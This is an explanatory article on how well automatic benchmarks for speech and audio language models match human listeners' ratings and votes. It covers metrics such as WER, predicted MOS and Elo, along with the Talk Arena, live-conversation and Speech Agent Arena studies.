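# How well automatic benchmarks for speech and audio language models agree with human listeners

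## What does an audio benchmark score, and what does a listener judge?

An audio model is a language model that takes sound as input and answers in text or speech. The terms large audio model (LAM or LALM), audio-language model (ALM) and spoken language model (SLM) mean much the same thing. Developers compare these models mostly on static benchmarks, in which a program scores each model's answers to a fixed set of recordings and questions, without any live user. Researchers also collect ratings or votes from people who read, hear or talk to the same systems. Whether the two methods rank the systems in the same order depends a good deal on what the program scored and what the person judged, and papers differ on both.

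### Three kinds of system

A speech-in, text-out model takes a recording and replies in text. A speech encoder turns the sound wave into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts these into a form a text language model can process, and the language model writes the reply one piece of a word at a time. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a speech-aware text language model. Ultravox and Voxtral are examples. A speech-to-speech system also generates sound. Its model produces representations of speech, and a decoder turns them into a waveform. OpenAI's GPT-realtime, Alibaba's Qwen-Omni and Kyutai's Moshi work this way.

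In a pipeline system, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a text language model answers the transcript, and, if the answer is spoken, a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, compares GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live with a pipeline of Parakeet for recognition, Gemma-4-31B for language and Kokoro for synthesis. The design's weakness is that the transcript drops paralinguistic cues, which are everything a voice conveys beyond the words, such as tone, emotion, emphasis, pace, accent and age. A sarcastic "great" and a sincere one are therefore transcribed identically. Arora and colleagues add that errors can compound from one part to the next and that running several parts in series takes time, but they still call the pipeline a strong baseline for many tasks.

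The boundaries between these types of model are less firm than their names suggest. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech-in text-out models with pipelines built on the same text model. It found Ultravox nearly indistinguishable from its matching pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The models it tested retained paralinguistic information internally but failed to use it. Experimenters also blur the boundaries when they attach a synthesiser to a model that outputs only text. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) gave every such model the same synthetic voice so that people could talk with it. A listener who dislikes Gemini in that kind of study may be reacting partly to the synthesiser.

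### What a program can score

The simplest automatic score is accuracy against a label. *AHELM* (2025), a broad benchmark for audio models, includes clips from MELD, a collection of television dialogue with emotion labels. In one clip, a speaker says that something "creeps me out" and then laughs. The model must answer with one of seven words (anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutral, sadness or surprise), and it scores 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. This measures whether the model can name an emotion on request, but not whether it would reply differently to a frightened caller than to a cheerful one, which is what the caller would notice.

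Accuracy also depends on how well a system follows instructions. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SOVA-Bench*, asked speech-to-speech systems whether a speaker was male or female. Mini-Omni2 was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the systems failed to follow the instruction at all, so Hou and colleagues separately reported how often each system answered and how often its answers were right.

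Word error rate (WER) applies to transcription. A program aligns the model's transcript with a reference transcript, counts the words that the model replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

In an example from *AHELM*, a speaker says "For a long time" over background noise and the model writes "For a long thyme". One wrong word out of four gives a word error rate (WER) of 25%. If the model instead wrote "Sure, the speaker says: for a long time", it would have all four words right, but the four added words would give a WER of 100%. Longer preambles raise the WER further, which is why *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 237% and 334% for two weak models.

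This formula weights every error equally. "Thyme" for "time" counts as much as a missing "not", though an assistant could probably recover from the misspelling and would do the opposite of what the user wanted without the "not". Benchmarks for speech-to-speech systems also apply WER to the output. Hou and colleagues transcribed each spoken reply and compared it with the text the system had generated alongside it. Mini-Omni2 scored 25.9%, mainly because its speech broke off too early. A low WER here means the voice pronounced the intended words intelligibly, but a dull, slow or inappropriate delivery of those words would score just as well.

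The traditional measure of how a voice sounds is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a clip, usually from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Listeners cost money, so engineers train neural networks to predict this average from the audio alone. The network in *UTMOS* (2022) was trained on synthetic speech that people had already rated. For each test item, the benchmark plays a spoken instruction to the system, records the spoken reply, and passes the recording to the network, which returns a number such as 3.7. Hou and colleagues ran this test with a later version of the same network and obtained averages from 2.43 for Moshi to 3.66 for Mini-Omni2. Mini-Omni2 had answered 0.37% of their general-knowledge questions correctly, but that did not affect its score because the network receives only the sound of the reply, not the question.

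Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, object to papers that report automatically predicted scores as MOS (mean opinion score), because the scores are not listeners' opinions. They recommend the term "predicted MOS" instead. They also warn that a predictor may do badly on speech that differs from its training data, such as speech in another language, and that it is hard to know in advance how much difference is too much.

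A model judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *AudioJudge*, distinguish three ways to use one: it can grade a single answer, compare an answer with a reference, or pick the better of two answers. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) gives a prompt for the third. The judge receives a spoken instruction and two spoken replies, and returns "1", "2" or "tie" with its reasons. The prompt includes a rule that a voice that announces "I am speaking excitedly" but sounds flat should rank below one that sounds excited. In a second version, the judge receives only transcripts of the replies, so it cannot apply that rule.

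In principle, a model judge can assess any quality a prompt can describe, including helpfulness, manner and tone, which labels and error counts don't cover. It is harder to establish which qualities affect its verdicts in practice. The stated reason for a verdict may have had nothing to do with it, and the only way to find out whether the verdicts resemble people's is to collect people's verdicts too.

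### What people can judge

Clip ratings come from telephone engineering. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) standard *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), still in force, describes how to run the tests. Each listener hears a short recording and chooses a scored category, and the experimenter averages the scores: ratings of 5, 4, 4 and 3 give a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.0. Listeners can notice noise, distortion, odd rhythm and mechanical delivery, but they usually hear each sentence in isolation, so they cannot tell whether it was a sensible reply. ITU's *Mean opinion score (MOS) terminology* (2016) accordingly has separate terms for listening quality and conversational quality, and for scores from people and scores from models.

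A MOS also depends on the test that produced it. Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale whatever they hear, so a middling voice scores well when the other voices in the test are poor. Cooper and colleagues conclude that comparing MOS values from different papers is not meaningful. Ratings of good voices also cluster at the top of the scale. As *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) points out, the labels "bad" and "excellent" each cover a wider range of perceived quality than the labels between them. Two voices that differ audibly may therefore both be rated five.

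In a pairwise preference test, a person compares two answers to the same request instead of rating each on a scale. The systems' names are hidden, and the person votes for the better answer, sometimes with the option of a tie. A platform that ranks systems by many such blind votes is called an arena. On Talk Arena, built by Li and colleagues, participants spoke a request of their own choosing, read two written replies and voted. Such votes can separate systems that would tie on a five-point scale. Voters may weigh anything, including facts, length, politeness and layout, but the vote alone doesn't record which of these decided it. It also doesn't show whether the winning answer was any good, since both may have been useless. Because Talk Arena's replies were written, its votes don't measure how a system sounds.

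Listeners' judgments also depend on how the question is worded. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) found that the voices people pick as most human are not always the ones they would choose to talk to.

To turn votes into a ranking, arenas generally use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each system i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

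P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Li and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side. Only differences in strength matter, and many arenas print them on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. On that scale the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

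With a gap of 100 points, the stronger system should win about 64% of votes, excluding ties (1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.64). Because the model gives each system a single strength score, it cannot represent one system beating another on factual questions but losing to it on small talk. It also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The remaining kind of judgement is a rating after a live conversation. Gan and colleagues had each participant talk with one system for ten minutes, typically for 15 to 25 turns, and then rate it on five six-point scales: overall satisfaction, speech understanding, naturalness, response quality and task effectiveness. This is the only one of the three methods in which a person can experience a long pause before each answer, a misheard name that spoils the rest of the call, or a failure to book the flight they asked for. The ratings are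 less precise, though, because each one covers the whole conversation and doesn't identify the turn that went wrong. Participants also couldn't compare systems directly, since each used only one. A strict rater therefore lowers the average of whichever system they were randomly assigned, and only a large number of conversations evens this out.

### How to compare two rankings

Studies of agreement usually report a correlation coefficient, a number from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). Three coefficients are in common use.

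Pearson's r measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when each system's benchmark score x is plotted against its human score y. With x̄ and ȳ for the averages,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so it reflects order and ignores distances. Kendall's τ looks at every possible pair of systems. It takes the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. (With ties the formula needs an adjustment.)

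Take five invented systems:

| System | Benchmark accuracy | Listeners' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 4.2 |
| B | 78% | 4.4 |
| C | 74% | 3.9 |
| D | 72% | 4.0 |
| E | 36% | 2.5 |

The five systems in the table make ten pairs. The benchmark ranks A above B and C above D, while listeners rank both pairs the other way. The two methods agree on the other eight pairs, so Kendall's τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's ρ is 0.8, and Pearson's r is 0.985. Pearson's r is so high because E is far behind on both measures, and one distant point is enough to determine the slope of a line. Without E, r drops to 0.74, ρ to 0.6 and τ to 0.33. A Pearson coefficient from one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a Kendall coefficient from another, and all of these coefficients are unreliable with so few systems.

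Speech researchers often prefer to compare ranks. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025), a competition in predicting listeners' ratings, used Spearman correlation as its main measure because people who evaluate audio generators mainly want to know how the generators rank. Lower WER is better, so a useful WER benchmark should correlate negatively with human scores unless the analyst flips the sign first.

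System-level agreement is how well two methods agree on the order of whole systems after averaging over many clips or votes. Item-level agreement is how often they agree on a single clip or pair of clips. The two can differ even when human ratings are compared with each other. *MOSNet* (2019) took ratings from a 2018 voice-conversion contest and repeatedly compared a subset with the full set. The Spearman correlation was 0.81 for single clips and 0.98 for systems. Averaging cancels most of the individual disagreements, and an automatic score can likewise rank systems well while misjudging many clips.

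### The example of text

Expectations about how well speech benchmarks match human judgment came from text-only models. The human standard for those models was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two anonymous models and vote. Li and colleagues note that popular static text benchmarks all correlated above 0.8 with the arena's results, and they name ARC-C (school science questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and AlpacaEval.

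*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusts AlpacaEval's scores for the length of the answers. AlpacaEval has 805 fixed instructions. A model judge compares each reply with a baseline model's reply and estimates the probability that it is better. Across 38 models, the resulting win rates had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena. But the judge favoured long answers, and a developer could raise a score just by prompting for more detail. Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression to separate out the effect of length, then recomputed the win rates with the difference in length set to zero. The correlation rose to 0.98.

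*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion on much weaker evidence. It compared 160 text benchmarks with the preferences of more than 2,000 paid annotators and found strong correlations for most kinds of request. But it tested only four models, all from the Llama 2 family and differing mainly in size, so almost any two measures that improve with size would have correlated. Even so, human scores for safety and for resistance to adversarial prompts correlated negatively with most of the benchmarks.

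Not every text benchmark reaches 0.8 either. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests whether models write to a requested length, had correlations of 0.50 to 0.78 with different categories of Chatbot Arena scores. The higher figures come from broad tests of knowledge and helpfulness, and in text, benchmark scores and votes are both based on written words. Li and colleagues took those higher figures as the standard speech benchmarks should meet, and none of the twenty they tried came near it.

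## Do benchmark scores predict which answer people prefer to a spoken question?

In the most direct test so far, benchmark scores predicted people's preferences poorly. Li and colleagues had people vote on six systems' written replies to spoken questions, then checked whether any of twenty static benchmarks ranked the systems in the same order. The best benchmark agreed with the voters on ten of the fifteen pairs of systems, compared with the seven or eight expected by chance.

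### Collecting the votes

Li and colleagues recruited 50 participants for each of the 15 pairs through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. Each participant could cast ten votes per pair, for a total of up to 7,500. Only about 484 different people took part, so many must have worked on more than one pair. All of them lived in the United States and had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT before, and they earned $2.50 for ten votes.

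Participants were asked to try anything they would expect of a voice assistant. The site gave no examples, to avoid steering them towards the researchers' own idea of an interesting question. It showed the two replies to each recording in random order and one character at a time. Language models produce text in chunks of varying size, and an observant user might otherwise have learned to recognise a system by its chunks. Voters could add a typed or spoken reason, and about 45% did.

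Five hundred votes are enough to measure a win rate fairly closely. If the votes were independent and there were no ties, a 50% win rate would have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. The real margin is somewhat wider because each person cast several votes. The comparison with benchmarks is much less certain because it includes only six systems.

### Two different rankings

Five of the six were audio models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, the Thai-English model Typhoon 1.5, and DiVA, which was trained to imitate a text language model. The sixth was a pipeline in which Whisper (large, version 2) transcribed the question and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered it. Li and colleagues had run nine systems on the benchmarks and picked these six because they most often placed near the top.

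The twenty benchmarks cover 14 tasks. Some concern the speaker's state of mind (humour, sarcasm, intent, emotion) and some the speaker's identity (language, accent, age, gender, relationship to the other speaker). The rest test understanding of the content, through tasks such as transcription, spoken questions and spoken instructions. The score for multiple-choice tasks is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. An answer's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it gave that answer with the share of true cases it found.

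GPT-4o came first on 6 of the 14 tasks and in the top three on 11. On every task, at least one audio model beat the pipeline. But voters ranked the pipeline first, DiVA second and GPT-4o third. The table lists the systems in the voters' order, with some of their scores.

| System, in voters' order | Accent | Age | Entity recognition | Spoken questions | Spoken instructions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
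| 1. Whisper + Llama 3 | 13.9 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 56.5 | 54.4 | 25% |
| 2. DiVA | 13.0 | 10.4 | 18.8 | 50.5 | 66.6 | 83% |
| 3. GPT-4o | 35.3 | 12.2 | 35.8 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 19% |
| 4. Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.5 | 7.9 | 23.6 | 64.2 | 59.2 | 17% |
| 5. Qwen2-Audio | 5.4 | 12.3 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 62.6 | 16% |
| 6. Typhoon 1.5 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 68.3 | 50% |
| Random guessing | 20.0 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | – | – |

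No benchmark exceeded a Kendall's τ of 0.33 or a Spearman's ρ of 0.49 with the votes. Accent classification reached both maxima. It agrees with the voters on ten pairs of systems and disagrees on five, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. This modest agreement is partly luck, because four of the six systems did worse than random guessing, and the pipeline's language model received only a transcript, which gives little indication of accent. The pipeline's lead of 0.9 points over DiVA still counts as one of the ten agreements.

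Other benchmarks came close to reversing the voters' order. Entity recognition, which tests understanding of the names and details in a spoken command, matches the votes on only two pairs of models (τ = −0.73). The result for spoken instructions is more surprising, since following them is close to an assistant's everyday work. Typhoon, which voters liked least, scored highest on that benchmark, and the pipeline scored lowest. DiVA's second place is also surprising given its word error rate of 83%. A possible explanation is that DiVA often answered recordings it should have transcribed, which ruins a transcription score but doesn't make an assistant worse.

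Newer systems have replaced these 2024 ones, so the ranking itself is now of historical interest, but how much it differed from the benchmark results still matters.

### Combining the benchmarks

Several weak predictors can predict well together if each captures something different. Li and colleagues first examined how much the twenty benchmarks differed, using principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of the scores that reproduce most of the differences between systems. Five combinations accounted for 95% of the variance, so Li and colleagues concluded that the twenty benchmarks measure only a few underlying abilities. The conference version of the study, *Mind the Gap* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025), lists the weights. Intent detection and instruction following dominate the first combination, and gender recognition dominates the second.

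Part of the apparent redundancy behind the 95% figure comes from having only nine systems. Nine systems can differ from one another in at most eight independent ways, however many tests they take, so the analysis could not have found more than eight components.

The next step was a regression that used the benchmarks together to predict votes. It treats each vote as a contest between a model A and a model B, leaves out ties, and records whether the voter preferred B. For each benchmark it takes the difference between the two scores, s_A and s_B, relative to their size:

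d = (s_B − s_A) / (|s_A| + |s_B|)

If A is the pipeline and B is GPT-4o, the spoken-question scores in the table give d = (65.2 − 56.5)/(65.2 + 56.5) = 0.07. A positive d means B scored higher on the benchmark.

Scores on many of the benchmarks are correlated, so a regression can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor for each predictor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of its variation that the other predictors account for. They excluded predictors with a factor above 10, which corresponds to a share above 90%. This removed 14 of the 20 datasets. After they averaged two transcription tests into one, five predictors remained: transcription, entity recognition, age recognition, gender recognition and spoken question answering.

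In simplified form, the regression is

log-odds that B wins = b₀ + b₁d₁ + … + b₅d₅ + u

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of B's chance of winning to its chance of losing. The weights b₁ to b₅ are fixed effects, meaning that each benchmark has one weight, which applies to every vote. The term u is a random effect for model identity, which gives each system its own adjustment. This allows a system to be more popular than its benchmark scores would predict, perhaps because it writes well.

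Marginal R², the share of the variation that the fixed effects explain alone, was 0.30. Conditional R², which adds the random effect, was 0.99. So the benchmark scores accounted for 30% of the variation, and another 69% depended on which systems were competing, for reasons the five predictors missed. An adjustment fitted separately to each system can absorb almost any pattern of popularity, so the 0.99 isn't evidence that the regression identified what voters liked. Voters also disagreed with one another about the same pairs of systems, so the regression could not have predicted 99% of individual votes correctly.

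Only age recognition (0.314) and spoken question answering (0.167) had significantly positive weights. Li and colleagues summarise this as two datasets out of twenty, which understates the predictive value of the others, because 14 were excluded and never received a weight. Those 14 included the accent test, which matched the votes better than any other single dataset.

The weights are unstable. If d were a plain subtraction, five predictors could fit almost any set of strengths for six systems exactly, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. Using relative differences reduces this flexibility only slightly. When Li and colleagues reran the regression without the random effect, the weight for transcription became positive.

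The weight for age is probably an artefact. Systems listen to a speaker and choose an age band, such as 31 to 45, and every system's macro F1 was below the 14.3 expected from random guessing. Macro F1 falls that low when a model keeps choosing the same band or declines to answer. Differences between such scores then reflect these answering patterns, and Li and colleagues suspect that the test measured systematic biases rather than ability.

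The formula for d also magnifies differences between low scores. Qwen2-Audio leads Typhoon by 7.3 points on the average of the two age tests, which gives d = 0.42. GPT-4o leads DiVA by 14.7 points on spoken questions, but d is 0.13. With six systems, a few inflated gaps that happen to match the direction of the votes are enough to produce a positive weight. That weight therefore gives a developer no reason to expect more votes from training a model to guess ages better.

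The weight for spoken question answering is easier to believe. It comes from Public-SG-Speech, whose questions were written from transcripts of the recordings, so a system can answer them all from the words alone. The same was true of most of what people asked on Talk Arena.

### What people asked and why they voted

To find out what people wanted, Li and colleagues grouped 1,000 of the requests by topic with a clustering program, then listened to 100 recordings themselves. Half were requests for knowledge, such as "What is galaxy?" Another 17% sought advice, 16% were small talk, and 10% set a task such as summarising a book. Li and colleagues estimate that people used speech mainly as a quick way to enter words in 77% of requests, those for knowledge, advice or tasks. Questions about mathematics or programming, which are common in text chat, were rare, presumably because equations and code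 are awkward to dictate.

In a sample of 100 reasons people gave for choosing a winner, the most common was the level of detail (31%), followed by helpfulness (24%), which included not refusing harmless questions. The next most common were replying in the right language (12%), accuracy (11%) and human-likeness (11%). People disagreed about human-likeness. One praised a model for being "friendly and inquisitive", while another liked an AI that admitted it could not have opinions. All five reasons concern the written reply. A system that misheard the question would lose on helpfulness or accuracy, but none of the main reasons was about whether a system noticed the speaker's tone.

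Such requests suited the pipeline's text model, Llama 3 8B. *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, examines why visitors there liked the larger Llama 3 70B. It reports that the model's replies were friendlier and more conversational than its rivals'. The model did best on open-ended requests and worst on closed technical ones, and its win rate against the top models fell from about 50% to 40% as requests became harder. The 8B model may differ, but Talk Arena's participants asked few of the questions on which Llama 3 was weak.

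### Bad benchmarks, or a task that hardly needed sound?

Manakul and colleagues cite Talk Arena as showing that static benchmarks predict human preferences poorly. That is accurate, but it leaves open whether the benchmarks are at fault. A test may measure sarcasm detection well without predicting which model explains galaxies better. Low correlations are unsurprising for the tests of emotion, accent, age and gender when people ask mostly factual questions in an ordinary voice. They would be more worrying if the participants had been upset, joking or speaking to the system with a child in the room.

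This defence doesn't apply to the tests of content. Participants wanted models to answer spoken questions and follow spoken instructions, and the pipeline came fourth of the six on spoken questions and last on spoken instructions. The benchmarks missed something that mattered to voters, whose stated reasons suggest they wanted a fuller answer, in the right language, from a model willing to give one. Tests that compare a short reply with a reference answer give little credit for any of this. Benchmarks may also underrate pipelines in general. In the later live-conversation study by Gan and colleagues, the pipeline came third of seven in satisfaction but fifth on benchmark score.

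The choice of systems also pushed the correlations down. Li and colleagues included only the strongest systems in the arena, and strong systems are harder to rank than a mixture of strong and weak ones. Two older models, PandaGPT and NExT-GPT, were tested on the benchmarks but not in the arena, and scored 25.7 and 6.4 on spoken instructions, far below the other six. If voters had ranked them seventh and eighth, all 13 new pairs would count as agreements and τ for spoken instructions would rise from −0.33 to 0.29, although the disagreement about the original six would remain. AlpacaEval's high correlation with Chatbot Arena came from 38 text models, so comparing it with Talk Arena's figures exaggerates the gap between text and speech. The choice of systems probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a benchmark that people use to choose among the best systems should separate those too.

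Talk Arena's votes have biases, several of which Li and colleagues point out. Each contest was a single question and answer, so the votes don't reflect how well a system remembers what the user said earlier. Participants were paid to think of questions, and the first ones that came to mind may differ from those people ask after months of use. Li and colleagues expect users to speak more naturally and emotively as they grow used to such systems, which would make paralinguistic cues matter more. Typhoon and Qwen2-Audio sometimes replied in Thai or Chinese to Americans who had spoken English, which probably contributed to their ranking at the bottom.

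A larger limitation is that the replies were written. GPT-4o was the only one of the six systems tuned for spoken conversation, and a brief reply that suits a listener can seem inadequate to a reader. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compared people's preferences when they read answers with their preferences when they heard a synthesiser read the same answers aloud. The two sets of preferences agreed at close to chance level, and length influenced listeners less than readers. Talk Arena's ranking is therefore weak evidence of which system people would have preferred to hear.

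Length and layout may have affected the order even among readers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the Chatbot Arena ranking changed under style control, a statistical correction for the length and formatting of replies. Li and colleagues fitted their Bradley-Terry model without such a correction, and 31% of voters' reasons mention detail, so it is hard to tell how much of the pipeline's lead came from better content and how much from longer answers.

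No one appears to have repeated Talk Arena's full comparison with newer systems. The closest counterpart is the speech-in, text-out leaderboard in *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which is based on votes from people using a chat platform for their own purposes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash shared first place among its eight models in March 2026. None of the eight is a pipeline, and *Voice Showdown* does not correlate the votes with static benchmarks, so neither of Talk Arena's main findings has yet been retested on this kind of vote.

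## Do benchmark scores predict satisfaction with a live voice conversation?

Two projects have collected people's judgements after live conversations with voice systems, and their results differ on how well benchmarks predict those judgements. Across the seven systems that Gan and colleagues tested, average scores across 40 benchmark tasks correlated fairly strongly with users' satisfaction. Across 25 newer systems in the Speech Agent Arena, run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, scores on tests of reasoning, customer service and turn-taking barely correlated with callers' preferences.

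### Ten minutes with one system

Gan and colleagues recruited 776 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific and randomly assigned each participant one system and one scenario. Open chat made up 20% of the conversations. In 40%, the participant had a goal adapted from a real text chat, such as planning a week of meals and exercise to lose weight. In the remaining 40%, the system had to operate simulated software for tasks such as shopping, messaging or booking travel. In one scenario, the system had to post about a food festival, find other people's posts about it and repost one.

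All seven systems ran inside the same voice-agent software, with the same tools and nearly the same instructions. GPT-4o-audio and the smaller GPT-4o-mini-audio produced their own speech. The other five, including a pipeline built around the text model GPT-4o-mini, shared one synthetic voice.

Parts of the study design probably affected the ratings. Participants read instructions on the rating page to be critical, to keep the top score for outstanding experiences and to expect most ratings to fall between 2 and 5. They earned an extra dollar for completing an assigned task, and in the software scenarios an on-screen panel showed which steps the system had completed. Success was therefore more visible and worth more to them than to most people using an assistant at home.

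The benchmark score came from 40 tasks in five published collections, with 15,964 items in all. Gan and colleagues rescaled each task to run from 0 to 1 and took the plain average:

Score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₄₀) / 40

Here s₁ is the system's average on the first task, and so on. The tasks include transcription, trivia, accent and emotion recognition, and refusing harmful requests. Because every task counts equally, the five tasks of predicted speech quality make up 12.5% of the score. Tool use and response time have one task each, or 2.5% apiece, although four in ten conversations depended on tools.

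| System | Overall satisfaction | Speech understanding | Naturalness | Response quality | Task effectiveness | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 4.98 | 5.37 | 4.37 | 5.12 | 4.95 | 0.575 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 5.19 | 4.22 | 4.94 | 4.67 | 0.589 |
| GPT-4o-mini (pipeline) | 4.51 | 5.16 | 4.13 | 4.77 | 4.75 | 0.498 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 4.87 | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.39 | 0.575 |
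| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 4.62 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | 3.69 | 4.74 | 3.55 | 4.30 | 4.18 | 0.466 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 3.34 | 4.04 | 3.06 | 3.72 | 3.55 | 0.384 |

The benchmark score has a Pearson correlation of 0.851 with overall satisfaction. Of the 21 pairs of systems, the two measures agree on 17, disagree on three and tie on one, which gives a Kendall's τ of about 0.67. That is twice the best figure for any single benchmark on Talk Arena, though an average of 40 tasks has an advantage over any one test. The Pearson correlation also drops to about 0.72 without Ultravox, which is last on every measure.

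The benchmark score identifies weak systems better than it ranks good ones. GPT-4o-audio and Qwen3-Omni both score 0.575 on the benchmark, yet users rated GPT-4o-audio 0.77 points higher, far more than the standard errors of about 0.1. Users also preferred the pipeline to Voxtral by half a point, although Voxtral's benchmark score is slightly higher.

Testing on more questions of the same kind would not close the gap between benchmark scores and satisfaction. Gan and colleagues picked 200 representative items, 1.3% of the total, and scores on those items correlated with satisfaction as well as scores on the full set did. Regressions that reweighted the items matched the satisfaction ratings more closely, but the published correlations include systems used to fit the regressions.

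### Frequent complaints and serious ones

Of the 741 participants who left comments, 621 complained or suggested an improvement, so these 621 include people who liked their system. Gan and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to summarise each comment, draw up 25 categories and sort the comments into them. A comment could fall into several categories. The main categories, and some others that matter for benchmarks, were as follows.

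| Complaint | Share of the 621 |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speaking style | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow responses | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too many words | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood intent | 13.2% |
| Audio glitches | 11.0% |
| Poor speech recognition | 8.7% |
| Incorrect or unreliable information | 4.7% |

Recognition errors and wrong facts, which static benchmarks test heavily, rank near the bottom of the faults people mentioned. Of the 621 people, 352 (56.7%) mentioned at least one conversational fault, such as robotic style, stilted conversation or wordiness. The study also reports 78.9%, but that figure is 490 mentions divided by 621 people, so anyone who named two of these faults counts twice.

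Naturalness received the lowest average of the five ratings for every system, and people complained about it most. Yet across the 776 conversations, it had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction, at 0.626, compared with 0.781 for task effectiveness and 0.773 for response quality.

How often people mention a fault doesn't show how much it lowers their rating. One participant found the speech "slightly robotic" but said the answers were sufficient and reasonable. Someone whose assistant never booked the meeting had less reason to be satisfied. A fault that all systems share also does little to explain why some conversations went better than others. A robotic style came up in 50.6% of comments about the pipeline, but also in 39.8% of those about GPT-4o-audio, the best-liked system. Task failures were more concentrated, coming up in 39.8% of comments about Ultravox compared with 23.7%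 overall.

The study doesn't show that naturalness is unimportant. The correlation between naturalness and satisfaction, 0.626, is substantial, and the dollar for finishing the task may have made participants put results first. When scores are averaged by system, satisfaction correlates with naturalness at 0.970 and with task effectiveness at 0.957, but with seven systems that difference is meaningless. The more natural systems were also the more useful ones, so the study can't separate the influence of the two on the ranking.

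GPT-4o-mini-audio drew slightly fewer complaints than average about robotic style, but 30.9% of the comments about it described a voice or language that changed unexpectedly, compared with 6.8% overall, and 18.6% described glitches. Users were much more satisfied with the pipeline built on GPT-4o-mini (4.51 against 3.69), whose separate text-to-speech voice was flat but steady. A speech-quality predictor that scores one reply at a time would not detect a voice that changes between replies.

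In the software scenarios, Gan and colleagues also measured the share of required steps that each system completed. It ranged from 30.1% for Ultravox to 67.7% for GPT-4o-audio and correlated with satisfaction at 0.87. The two measures ranked 18 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.71. But users rated Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o-mini-audio almost equally for task effectiveness (3.93 and 3.80), although Qwen3-Omni completed 19 percentage points fewer of the steps (36.6% against 55.7%). Each average rating comes from about 45 people, too few to say which was really higher.

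### Preference and success in the Speech Agent Arena

In the Speech Agent Arena, which opened in August 2026, paid and screened participants compare two systems instead of rating them. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* gives an example in which the caller plays a new dental patient. The caller provides a member number, asks for Tuesday at 9:30, accepts the earliest free morning if that slot is taken, and has the system read the booking back. The caller does this with both systems, whose identities are hidden, and then must choose the better conversation, with no ties allowed. The arena has 15 scenarios of this kind, in which the system must use tools, and 20 that need only conversation, such as asking about a swimming pool's Sunday hours.

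The arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert preferences into Elo-style scores, with GPT-Realtime-1.5 fixed at 1,000. It also reports a task success rate for the tool scenarios. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, one model judge first excludes calls in which the participant abandoned or changed the task. A second judge then reads the transcript and the log of tool calls. It counts a success only if the system made every required final tool call with the right details, such as the correct day for a booking, and took no final action that the caller hadn't requested.

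Preference and task success had different leaders in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal reasoning setting, ranked first in preference with 1,046 points, but its task success rate was only 74.6%. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 had the highest success rate, 94.7%. Its preference score was 908 in Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*. Given that 138-point gap, callers would be expected to choose Gemini in about 69% of direct comparisons, although it failed at the task about five times as often. Artificial Analysis' explanation is that some calls sound as though the action went through when it didn't.

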